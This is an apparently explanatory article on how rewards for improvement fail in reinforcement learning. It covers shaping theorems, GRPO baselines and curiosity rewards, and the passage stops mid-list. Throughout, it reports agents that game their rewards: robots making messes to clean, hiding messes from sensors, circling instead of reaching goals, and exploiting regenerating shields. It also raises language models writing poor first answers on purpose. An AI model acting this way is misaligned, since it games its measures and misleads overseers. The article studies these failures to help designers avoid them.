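# Rewarding improvement instead of absolute state: how such objectives fail

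## What it means to reward improvement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Many designers reward the program for how good a situation is, or for reaching a goal. Others reward change, such as how much cleaner a floor became, how much a student learned, or how much a second answer improves on the first. Rewards for change are used in robotics, in research on artificial curiosity, in training language models, and in work on limiting the damage that AI systems do. Because improvement is measured from a starting point, a program that can make the starting point worse can often earn more reward than one that just does the job well.

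The standard example is a robot that cleans an office. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". Russell and Norvig had already warned in a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) that if the score is the amount of dirt an agent cleans up, some clever agent will bring dirt in every morning and clean it up again. They prefer to measure how clean the floor is, though they concede that weighing the dirt is easier.

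A robot rewarded for the room being clean loses reward for as long as a mess remains, so it gains nothing by making messes to clean up. Rewarding the absolute state fixes only this fault. Amodei and colleagues also imagine a robot whose reward depends on an office free of messes, and suggest that it might disable its own vision, cover the messes with something opaque, or hide from people who could point out new ones. These tricks fool the measurement, and any reward that relies on a sensor is vulnerable to them. Rewarding improvement adds a separate problem, because the robot can gain reward by making messes and cleaning them up even when its sensors are perfect.

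### States, rewards and scores

The robot is an *agent*. At each moment it is in a *state* (where it stands, what lies on the floor) and picks an *action*, after which the environment moves to a new state and gives a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time. Designers usually make later rewards count for less with a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines the value of a policy as the return it earns on average. Training is a search for policies of high value.

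Let Φ(s) be a *state score*, a number for how good state s is. A *level reward* is based on Φ at each moment. An *improvement reward* is based on the change in Φ, Φ(next state) − Φ(state), or on the difference between Φ and some other reference, called the *baseline*.

Course slides from Drake University compare two rewards for a robot vacuum cleaner, one point for each square it cleans or one point per clean square per time step. Suppose the floor has ten squares, one of them dirty, and the robot works for ten steps without discounting. A tidy robot cleans the dirty square at once and then stands still. It earns 1 point under the first reward and 100 under the second. A churning robot cleans the square, soils it, cleans it again, and so on until the end. It earns 5 points under the first reward and 95 under the second. The reward per cleaning is a *clipped difference*, which counts rises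 in the state score and ignores falls. If the designer also subtracted a point for each soiling, the reward would be a *signed difference*, and the churning robot's five gains and five losses would cancel.

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as happens above with the tidy robot and the churning robot. They also prove that when an agent may choose among all policies, including random ones, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. Nearly every imperfect reward is hackable by this definition, so the label alone tells a designer little. How easily the agent can reach the bad policy matters more, and that depends on the surroundings as well as the reward. In their own example, a household robot also earns a reward for each room it cleans, but it can only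 choose which of three rooms to clean, so it cannot churn by soiling rooms and cleaning them again.

### What designers compare, and why

The simplest improvement reward compares each state with the one before it. Designers use it when the real goal is reached too rarely to learn from. In the dungeon game NetHack, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) reports that success is so rare that rewarding it alone gives no usable signal. Trainers commonly reward the game score instead, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends. At a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. A progress reward tracks the real goal more closely. It scores each state by estimating how near the agent is to finishing, and gives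 a small reward for every step closer.

Curiosity researchers compare a learner with its earlier self. An agent that gets no reward for hours needs some reason to explore, and novelty seems a natural one. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the game Pokémon Red that earned reward for every screen unlike those it had stored. It left the starting room quickly but lingered in the first town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing new screens. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem. The developer solved it here by raising the threshold for what counted as new. A more general solution could be to reward *learning progress*, the rate at which an agent's predictions or skills improve, because an agent can't get better at predicting static and so should earn no reward for watching it.

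People who train language models sometimes reward a model for how much its second attempt improves on its first. If only the final answer earns reward, the model may learn to give a good first answer and never revise it, and so get no practice at correcting mistakes. Rewarding the improvement is meant to train correction directly.

In other settings the designer wants to reward only what the agent itself contributed. A tutor with strong pupils should not earn more than a better tutor with weak ones, so the designer subtracts the pupils' marks on a test taken before the lessons from their final marks. An agent that speeds up computer programs earns reward for how fast its program runs relative to a reference program. A robot in a team of fifty learns little from a team score that the other forty-nine mostly determine, so its designer can subtract the score the team would have reached without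 that robot, or with it taking a default action. Researchers call the result a *difference reward*.

The most speculative comparison is between the actual world and an imagined one in which the agent did nothing, with the agent penalized for the difference. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but an office holds countless other things that a robot might break. An impact penalty applies to whatever the agent changes, and the agent's behaviour then depends heavily on which imagined world is the baseline.

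### How the incentive goes wrong

In *sabotage-then-repair*, an agent lowers the state score to earn the reward for restoring it. For example, a robot tips out the waste bin and then sweeps up. A *manufactured setback* is a new problem, or a poor starting point, that the agent creates so that it has something to overcome, as when a language model writes a wrong first answer that it can then correct. In *baseline manipulation*, the agent changes the reference but not the result. For example, it slows down the reference program so that its own program looks fast.

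These cases overlap, since a spoiled first answer is also a lowered baseline, but the distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Penalizing losses removes the gain from tipping over the bin, but it doesn't prevent gains from slowing the reference program, because the slowdown is never recorded as a loss.

The churning robot does its own soiling, but an agent can also earn repeated reward when something else undoes its progress. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a benchmark in which each learning agent controls one unit in a battle. Its designers rewarded the agents for damage to enemy units' health or shields. The shields of one race in the game, the Protoss, regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to hold off when they could have destroyed Protoss units, let the shields recover, and strike again. The reward counted every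 shield point the agents removed but subtracted nothing for the points that came back.

Baseline manipulation has also occurred in practice. PAIRED trains an agent, the protagonist, on levels that another program generates. The generator's reward is the score of a rival agent, the antagonist, minus the protagonist's score. PAIRED's developers meant this to produce levels that are demonstrably solvable but still too hard for the protagonist. When they tried the method on a simulated robot, with the generator setting the forces on the robot's joints, the generator appeared to tell the two agents apart. Dharna and colleagues report that it pushed noticeably harder on the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. The gap between their scores grew, and training failed. The developers never fully established how the generator recognised which agent it faced. Both stories are first-hand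 anecdotes without measured rates, so they show that these failures happen but not how often.

### A subtraction that is not a goal

Policy-gradient methods commonly subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce noise, which looks like rewarding improvement but is different. These methods sample an action a in state s, observe its reward R, and shift the policy's parameters by R·∇log π(a|s), where ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes a more probable in s. If every answer to a question earned between 100 and 101 points, each sampled answer would get a large push upward, with bad answers pushed almost as much as good ones, and the difference would emerge only over many samples. Trainers therefore subtract a typical reward b and use R − b in place of R, so that answers that beat the typical reward become more probable and the others less probable.

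GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a standard method for training language models to reason, sets b to the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes eight answers and three are correct, at one point each. The average is 0.375, so subtracting it gives each correct answer 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. *CoRPO* (2025) describes the method as measuring performance against other sampled answers instead of absolute correctness. That is accurate for any single answer, and it raises the question of whether a model could gain by answering badly most of the time so that its occasional good answer stands out.

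Subtracting a baseline b from the reward R does not change the average policy update, as long as b does not depend on the action. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives a short proof. The average contribution of b to the update is b·Σₐ∇π(a|s). The probabilities of all actions sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so this equals b·∇1, which is zero. The update therefore still points, on average, towards a higher expected reward, and with a good choice of b it varies less. The paper also notes that the values of R − b within a group always sum to zero. If the objective were to maximize that sum, the best and worst policies would score the same.

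The group average does depend on each answer, because it includes that answer's reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows why this is harmless. With K answers in a group, subtracting the full average from an answer's reward gives (K − 1)/K times the result of subtracting the average of the other answers' rewards. In the example, 0.625 is seven eighths of 5/7. This constant factor changes only the size of the training step.

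A true improvement reward differs from GRPO in which actions receive credit. If one model writes two attempts and the reward is the second attempt's score minus the first's, the update multiplies that difference by the gradients for both attempts. A bad first attempt enlarges the difference, so training can make bad first attempts more probable. In GRPO, a bad answer also raises R − b for the other answers in its group, but its own gradient is multiplied only by its own low R − b.

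Some variations on plain subtraction do alter what the model learns, without making failure pay:

- GRPO in its original form also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For answers marked right or wrong, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds that the method then maximises something close to arcsin√p, where p is the chance of a correct answer. This still rises with p. It shifts weight towards extreme prompts: in large groups, a small gain on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time counts about 2.3 times as much as the same gain on one it solves half the time.
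- Groups in which all answers are right, or all wrong, yield no update. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, set them aside and find that in the remaining groups the average runs too high on hard prompts, so that correct answers get too little credit. Over all groups the error vanishes, and even in the mixed ones a correct answer never gets a negative push.
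- In tasks with several turns, GRPO subtracts an estimate made for the opening state where one for the current state belongs. Mishra and colleagues call the growing mismatch a bias. By their own proof, though, a number that the current action cannot affect still averages out of the gradient, so the cost should be noise.

The argument requires each answer's reward to depend on that answer alone. Trainers who want varied output often break this condition by adding a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected update then becomes the gradient of an answer's own reward plus α times its effect on its neighbours' rewards, with α = −1/(K − 1). To raise the group's total reward, α would have to be +1. Because α is negative, GRPO reinforces an answer for lowering its neighbours'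 rewards, so training can now exploit a baseline that was harmless before.

With two answers per prompt, the bonus disappears. Suppose both answers have quality 0.8 and the reward is 0.8 × (1 + 2d), where d is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers earn 2.4 each and two identical ones earn 0.8 each, but in both cases each answer's reward equals the group average, so its score relative to that average is zero. In larger groups, a pairwise bonus keeps only part of its proper weight: a third with four answers, three sevenths with eight, and always less than half.

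Gao and colleagues tested this on a nine-billion-parameter model, training it to match the distribution of human answers to opinion-survey questions. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model converge on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Their corrected method cut the error to 0.08. It credits each answer with the change it causes in the group's average reward. This is a difference reward, of the kind designers use for teams.

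## How gains and losses add up

If a state score runs through 3, 7, 5 and 9, its signed differences are +4, −2 and +4. They add up to 6, which is the last score minus the first. The same holds for any sequence. If Φ₀, Φ₁, …, Φₙ are the scores at successive moments, then

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀.

When signed changes in score are added up without discounting, every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is called *telescoping*. An agent rewarded this way therefore gains nothing by lowering the score and raising it again.

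The agent also loses nothing by letting the state get worse and restoring it later. A robot that leaves an office filthy from Monday to Thursday and cleans it on Friday gets the same total reward as one that keeps it clean all week, because the changes in between cancel out and only the first and last scores matter. If the reward were based on how clean the office is each day, the second robot would get more. With equal totals, any small advantage to delaying, such as a little electricity saved by not cleaning until Friday, is enough to make delay the higher-scoring choice.

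Discounting breaks the tie in favour of the clean office. The difference Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ now counts γᵗ times. Each score Φₜ after the first therefore enters with weight γᵗ⁻¹ as the end of one change and with weight −γᵗ as the start of the next, which leaves (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹Φₜ. If the score stays within fixed bounds and the run never ends, the total is

−Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …).

The second bracket is the return of a level reward. Multiplying it by the positive number 1 − γ and subtracting Φ₀ does not change how policies rank, as long as they all start from the same state. So with discounting, rewarding signed differences gives an agent the same goal as rewarding the level. In a run that stops after n steps, the last score keeps its full weight γⁿ⁻¹, so the final state counts for more than it would under a level reward.

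Suppose an office scores 10 when tidy and 0 when wrecked, the agent can switch between the two in one step, and γ = 0.9. An agent that leaves a tidy office alone earns 0. One that wrecks it and tidies it on the next step earns −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1. If the repair takes ten steps instead of one, the loss is about 6.5.

When differences are clipped so that losses count as zero, an agent can earn more by repeatedly wrecking and tidying an office than by tidying it once. Suppose the office starts out wrecked and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that tidies it and then leaves it alone earns 10. An agent that alternates between tidying and wrecking it forever earns 10 + 0.81 × 10 + 0.81² × 10 + …, which is 10/0.19, or about 52.6. Once the office is tidy, the agent can only earn more by wrecking it first. Lowering γ to make the agent more short-sighted doesn't remove this incentive, because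 cycling earns 10/(1 − γ²), which is more than 10 for any γ between 0 and 1.

A designer might choose a reward between these cases, one that subtracts only part of each loss, so that the agent doesn't become too timid. If the reward subtracts a fraction λ of each loss, wrecking and tidying earns −10λ + 9, which is positive whenever λ is below 0.9. Even if the reward subtracts four fifths of every loss, the agent is one point better off after one round.

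### Rewards for arriving but not for leaving

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, encountered the problem with clipped differences while training a program to ride a simulated bicycle. The program had to stay upright and ride to a goal at the same time. Balancing alone was hard. Randløv (1998) describes that part of the work in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish article on how to teach a computer to ride a bicycle. At every step the program observed the lean of the bicycle and the position of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. It received a penalty only when it fell. On average it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

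Randløv and Alstrøm first tried to get the bicycle to the goal by rewarding it for riding towards the goal, without penalizing it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's (2016) seminar slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their explanation that the reward itself encouraged the circling. For example, on a circle with a 30-metre radius, far from the goal, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer during one half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other. If the reward were proportional to the distance gained, the bicycle would be rewarded for 60 metres of progress on every lap. With an equal penalty for distance lost, the total reward for a lap would be zero.

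Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states leading to a goal worth 100 points, where each step subtracts 1 point and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the pair gains 1 point. The agent can repeat the pair as often as it likes and still collect the 100 points afterwards, so it always scores higher by delaying the goal further. If each step back also loses an extra 3 points, the pair loses 2 points, the same as before the designer changed the rewards.

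Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of a soccer robot that earns extra reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. Each touch is rewarded as a new arrival at the ball, and losing contact carries no penalty. Parr offers this as a teaching example, without measurements, and remarks that balancing the two rewards is hard. A rough calculation shows why. With γ = 0.99, touching the ball on every other step forever is worth about 50 single touches, so vibrating can be better than scoring once if a touch is worth more than a fiftieth of a goal.

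Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, measured the effect in a simplified bicycle problem. Their agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid from one corner to the opposite one. One version earned an extra point for every move right or down, towards the goal. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, this version got worse at the task with training, because it learned to earn more reward by going round in a loop. With the discount factor γ they used, 0.99, moving right and left forever is worth about 50 points, while the direct route of 38 moves is worth about 32, even with a point for reaching the goal.

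OpenAI has described a racing-game agent that also went round in circles instead of finishing. Designers now often penalize moving away from the goal from the start. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks, which researchers use to test whether agents can reach a target safely, the reward at each step is proportional to the agent's previous distance from the target minus its current distance.

### Shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

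Randløv and Alstrøm wanted a bicycle that reached its goal, and they added the reward for approaching it only as a hint. Researchers call such hints *shaping*, after the psychologists who trained rats to press a lever by first rewarding any movement towards it. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which hints a designer can add to any task without changing the best policy. The added reward must have the form

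F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state),

where Φ can be any bounded function of the state. This is *potential-based shaping*, and Φ is the *potential*. Their theorem is that a policy is optimal for the original reward plus F exactly when it is optimal for the original reward alone.

Telescoping gives a short proof. Let the agent pass through any sequence of states with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on. The discounted shaping rewards are

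(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + ….

The term γΦ₁ cancels −γΦ₁, the term γ²Φ₂ cancels −γ²Φ₂, and so on, so after n steps only γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀ remains. Since γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γⁿΦₙ approaches zero as n grows, and the total approaches −Φ₀ whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal for the same reason.

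In the tidy office example, shaping gives exactly the same total reward for leaving the office alone as for wrecking it and tidying it again. With a potential of 10 for tidy and 0 for wrecked, and a discount factor of 0.9, leaving the office alone for two steps earns −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. Wrecking it and then tidying it earns −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added reward not of this form changes the best policy in some task. Parr explains the intuition for the case without discounting. The added rewards must sum to zero around every closed loop, just as the climbs and descents of a round trip cancel. If some loop has a positive sum, there is a task in which an agent earns more by repeating the loop than by doing the job. If every loop sums to zero, the total along a route depends only on where the route starts and ends. One can then define Φ(s) as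 the total along any route from a fixed reference state to s, and the added reward is a difference in Φ.

The converse applies when the designer doesn't know how the environment behaves. Other rewards can be safe in a known environment. For example, a reward for every forward step is harmless on a track where the agent can't turn back. Partial knowledge of the environment may not be enough to make other rewards safe, though. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential-based shaping is the only safe addition even if the guarantee has to hold for only a much smaller set of environments.

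### Where the run ends

The proof assumed an infinite run, but training runs end. The remainder γⁿΦₙ then stays in the total, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to stop. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the agent earns 1,000γ by entering the first exit and 100 + 10γ by entering the second. It therefore prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

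The remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state where a run stops, including states where it stops only because time has run out. The final step then subtracts any shaping reward the agent gained earlier in the run. Grześ shows that an earlier proposal, dropping the shaping reward on the final step, fails because the states just before the exits can have equally misleading potentials. For the case without discounting, Klassen adds the condition that every policy must eventually reach an end state that the agent cannot leave and that yields no further reward.

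Setting the final potential to zero makes sense when the reward is only a hint, but it would ruin a reward meant to make improvement the goal. For example, a tutor's reward might be the pupils' final marks minus their starting marks. If the final marks counted as zero, the reward would be the negative of the starting marks, however good or bad the lessons were. The shaping theorem therefore shows only that one kind of improvement reward has no effect on the best policy, not that rewarding improvement is safe, and the goal has to come from somewhere else.

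A line of algebra separates the two:

Φ(next) − Φ(state) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(state)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next).

The signed difference Φ(next) − Φ(now) equals [γΦ(next) − Φ(now)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next), where γ is the discount factor. The bracketed term is shaping, which favours no policy over another. Under discounting, the incentive to pursue the signed difference therefore comes entirely from (1 − γ)Φ(next), a small reward for the level of Φ in the next state. A designer who adds a plain signed difference to a task adds a mild preference for high scores as well as a hint that guides learning.

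Jeon, Heim and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, when they trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They added rewards for upright posture, body height and symmetrical joints, as levels in one version and as changes in another. Training became unstable with γ in the shaping term, so they replaced it there with 1, while the agent still discounted by 0.99. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. By the algebra above, they added shaping plus one hundredth of a level reward. A factor below the agent's γ would have been worse, because it leaves a penalty on high scores.

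Rewarding changes instead of levels sped up learning only marginally, but it made the choice of weights matter less. Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Results stayed much steadier with rewards for changes, whereas large weights on levels made the robot hold its posture at the expense of running well. Rewards for changes also pulled the robot less strongly towards its target height of 0.60 metres. It averaged 0.639 metres with them and 0.596 metres with rewards for levels.

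### What shaping does during training

The theorem concerns which policy is best in the end and doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds it. Many agents learn by estimating the return from each action and updating the estimate after every step. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, find that the starting values of these estimates can determine whether shaping helps at all. They gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid an ideal potential, the true value of every state. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at zero, but failed to settle on the best route within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

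A small improvement can earn a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.9, a rise in the potential from 10 to 11 earns 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. A rise earns less than zero if it is smaller than Φ(state) × (1 − γ)/γ, which here is about 1.1. The long-run totals are still correct, but early in training the agent relies mostly on immediate rewards, which discourage it from making a good move in this case.

To fix this, Müller and Kudenko shift the potential of every state by the same amount, except where a run ends. Subtracting 10 in the example turns the rise from 10 to 11 into a rise from 0 to 1, which earns 0.9. In their grid experiments, only the shift that matched both the starting estimates and the task's own rewards led to the best route within 250,000 steps. But in the version where the agent lost a point at every step, some runs with that shift failed completely. With γ = 0.95 and estimates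 that start at zero, the formula lowers the potentials by 20. Since the potential returns to zero when a run ends, the agent earns a bonus of almost 20 for any ending, even one forced by the time limit. Some agents got stuck moving in and out of a square where an earlier run had timed out. This problem did not appear when Müller and Kudenko trained neural networks on two standard control tasks.

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using an approximation of each state's true value as the potential, but if the designer already knew those values, the agent would have little left to learn. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) instead use the agent's own current estimate of a state's value, multiplied by a constant η. They prove that, for problems small enough to list every state, learning converges and the best policy stays the same if η lies between −1 and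 (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). On 40 Atari games, the method sped up learning, with the best overall results at η of about 2. The upper limit (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) is never above 1 for any discount factor γ, so the proof doesn't cover the setting that worked best. Their game-by-game comparison also picks the best of six values of η for each game, which makes the method look better than it would with one fixed η.

The terms still cancel if the potential changes over time, as long as each state's potential is subtracted at the same value at which it was added. Harutyunyan and colleagues let the agent learn, during training, a potential that depended on its actions as well as its states. They wanted to turn arbitrary advice, such as a reward for moving right or down, into safe shaping, and they argued that the best policy would stay the same if the potential started at zero.

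Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, show that this is false. If one starts adding at a later moment, what remains is minus the potential at that moment for the agent's state and action. By then the potential is no longer zero, and because it differs between actions, it can change which one the agent chooses. They derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but with this correction, good advice no longer sped up learning in their tests. They had more success with a method that pushes the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and gradually stops.

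### Rewarding only new records

A designer can also prevent cycling by rewarding only new records. The program stores the highest score so far, the *high-water mark*, and the agent earns the amount by which a new score exceeds it. Many hedge funds calculate their managers' performance fees this way. In the office example, the first tidying earns 10 and sets the record at 10, so repeatedly wrecking and tidying the office earns nothing more.

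If the agent is rewarded only for raising its record, its total reward without discounting is the highest score it reaches minus its starting score. The sum telescopes as before, but with changes in the record instead of changes in the score. Since the record can't fall, the agent has a reason to reach a high score but no reason to keep it.

The table shows the discounted return for three ways of behaving, starting from a wrecked office with γ = 0.9.

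| Reward at each step | Tidy it and leave it tidy | Tidy and wrecked in alternate steps | Tidy it, then wreck it for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the next state | 100 | 52.6 | 10 |
| Signed difference | 10 | 5.3 | 1 |
| Clipped difference | 10 | 52.6 | 10 |
| High-water mark | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Potential-based shaping alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The signed differences add up to a tenth of the level rewards in every case, as the formula implies. The high-water mark gives all three the same return, so an agent that permanently wrecks the office scores as well as one that looks after it.

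Rewarding only increases in the high-water mark can also favour the worse of two policies. Suppose one agent jumps to a score of 10 and falls to 0 on the next step, while another gains one point per step for ten steps and then holds its position. The high-water mark gives the first agent 10 and the second about 6.5, while signed differences give them 1 and 6.5. An agent rewarded for new highs should therefore choose a quick peak over lasting progress when it can't have both.

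The high-water mark removes the reward for repairing damage, whether the robot caused the damage to get that reward or someone else caused it. If a visitor wrecks the office after the robot has tidied it, the robot gets no reward for cleaning up, because the score only returns to its previous high. Signed differences reward that repair in full.

Noisy measurements also let an agent raise its record just by asking for more readings. Suppose the state never changes but each reading has a random error that follows a bell curve. The highest of ten readings will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score, and the highest of a hundred about 2.5. With undiscounted signed differences, the errors in the middle readings cancel, and only those in the first and last remain.

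One could reward the agent for each new best score and, at the end, subtract any drop from its best score to its final one. Without discounting, the total is (best − start) − (best − final) = final − start, which is the plain signed difference again. With discounting, the penalty comes too late to have much effect. At γ = 0.9, a 10-point penalty after 50 steps lowers the agent's return by about 0.05.

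### When damage can pay

Suppose an agent lowers the score by D points and restores it k steps later. If it is rewarded for the signed change in score at each step, its total discounted reward is γᵏD − D, which is never above zero. The agent can gain from doing damage only if something changes this total, which can happen in several ways.

- **The reward leaves out losses.** If the agent bears only a share λ of each loss, damage pays whenever λ is less than γᵏ. The bicycle bore none of its losses, so circling paid. The same can happen when a designer spares the agent losses that it didn't cause, as with the StarCraft agents that waited for enemy shields to regenerate. A learner that earns reward for every gain in skill could likewise forget a skill and relearn it.

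- **The measurement misses a loss or records it late.** A single instrument gives some protection, because a spill that a camera can't see leaves the reading unchanged, and so does mopping it up. The danger is greater when one instrument records damage and another records repair. A robot might earn reward by the weight of dirt in its dust bag and lose reward for spills on camera, in which case it can profit by spilling dirt under a table. Delay has a similar effect. If the robot's repair counts after one step but the camera registers the damage only after ten, a 10-point loss with γ = 0.9 yields a profit of about 5.5.

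- **The loss falls outside the scored period.** The total contains −Φ₀, so every point an agent takes off the score before scoring begins is worth a point if it can restore it straight afterwards. Damage after the last measurement costs nothing. If the office stays as it is between episodes, an agent that wrecks it in each gap can earn 10 points per episode for tidying it, though it learns to do so only if training credits the wrecking with the later reward. A level reward gives no such incentive, because it doesn't subtract the starting score.

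- **The yardstick changes.** Suppose test A gives state x 10 points and state y none, while test B does the reverse, and the designer measures each step's change with A and B in turn. An agent that moves from y to x under A, and back to y under B, gains 10 points every step while getting nowhere. Charging losses in full doesn't help, since neither test ever registers one. Scoring every step on one sealed test, which the agent can neither see nor choose, makes the terms cancel again.

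- **The agent can influence the baseline.** If the reward is Φ minus a baseline B, taking a point off B is worth as much as adding a point to Φ, and it may be much easier. As with the slowed reference program, charging for losses doesn't prevent this.

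## Learning progress as a reward for curiosity

In curiosity research, the state score measures how well the learner predicts what happens next, or how often it succeeds at a task. The first curiosity rewards, however, were for predicting badly. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an earlier design that rewarded a program whenever its *world model*, the part that predicts the next observation, was wrong. Training was meant to correct the errors, which would end the reward and send the program on to something new. But errors about anything random never stop, so the program can keep earning reward from them, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

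Suppose an agent's prediction error in a new room halves with each visit (1, ½, ¼ and so on), while its error on a screen of static stays at 1. If the reward equals the error, the agent never gets more than 2 in total from the room, but it gets 1 from the static at every step. If the reward equals the fall in error, the agent gets at most 1 in total from the room and nothing from the static.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by adding a television to a simulated maze. Agents with an error-based reward learned much more slowly, although in long runs some learned to reach the goal consistently. Ignoring whatever the agent can't influence doesn't solve the problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that a method built on that principle proved vulnerable once the agent had a remote control for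 the television. The source of surprise doesn't have to be random, either. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of a robot that keeps running into a wall because it can't predict the bounce. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but the robot knows too little about its own body and the wall to work it out.

Schmidhuber's solution was to reward reductions in the world model's expected error. A second module learns to estimate this error for each situation, and the program adjusts the estimate after every experience. The reward, which can be negative, is the old estimate minus the new one. On static, the estimate settles at a high value and the reward averages zero. Schmidhuber tried this in a small world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The world model's error on the fixed reactions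 fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The experiment did not include the older error-based reward, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding noise.

### Comparing like with like

A designer might measure progress as the fall in a robot's average error between a few minutes ago and now. This measure fails as soon as the robot has more than one thing to do. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* describes a robot that first tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its error drops sharply, so it earns a large reward even though it has learned nothing.

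This is the changing yardstick of the previous section, with each activity as a separate test. If the error is 0.9 for the leaf and 0.1 for the wall, turning from the leaf to the wall earns 0.8 and turning back loses 0.8, so the total reward for a round trip is zero. But the robots that Oudeyer and colleagues criticise choose the action with the largest expected immediate drop in error, and that drop can be larger for switching to an easy activity than for getting better at a hard one. If the designer also replaced negative rewards with zero, every round trip would earn 0.8.

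Oudeyer and Kaplan give two remedies. The first, their version of Schmidhuber's, compares the prediction error for a situation just before and just after the model learns from it. The second groups similar situations into regions and compares recent errors in a region with earlier errors in that region. Both remove the reward for switching to the wall, but they differ in how they treat forgetting.

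Progress can also mean improvement in control. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) distinguish knowledge-based rewards, which concern prediction, from competence-based ones, which concern reaching goals that the agent sets for itself. An agent can be good at prediction but not at control. For example, a robot may predict perfectly well that a cup will fall without being able to catch it. In Oudeyer and Kaplan's formula for competence progress, the reward for trying a goal is the agent's final distance from it on an earlier attempt minus its final distance now, so goals that are already easy or hopeless earn nothing.

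### An algorithm that chooses what to practise

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019) uses competence progress to decide what a simulated robot arm should practise. The arm faces two cubes on a table and has four kinds of task: reach a point, push a cube to a target, pick up a cube and place it somewhere, and stack one cube on the other. A single neural network learns all four.

1. In about one episode in ten, the robot tests itself on a randomly chosen task, without the random variation that it otherwise adds to its actions. It stores a 1 for success and a 0 for failure.
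2. For each task, it averages the latest *l* results and the *l* results before those. The difference between the two averages is the learning progress.
3. It drops the minus sign from any negative progress, which gives the *absolute learning progress*.
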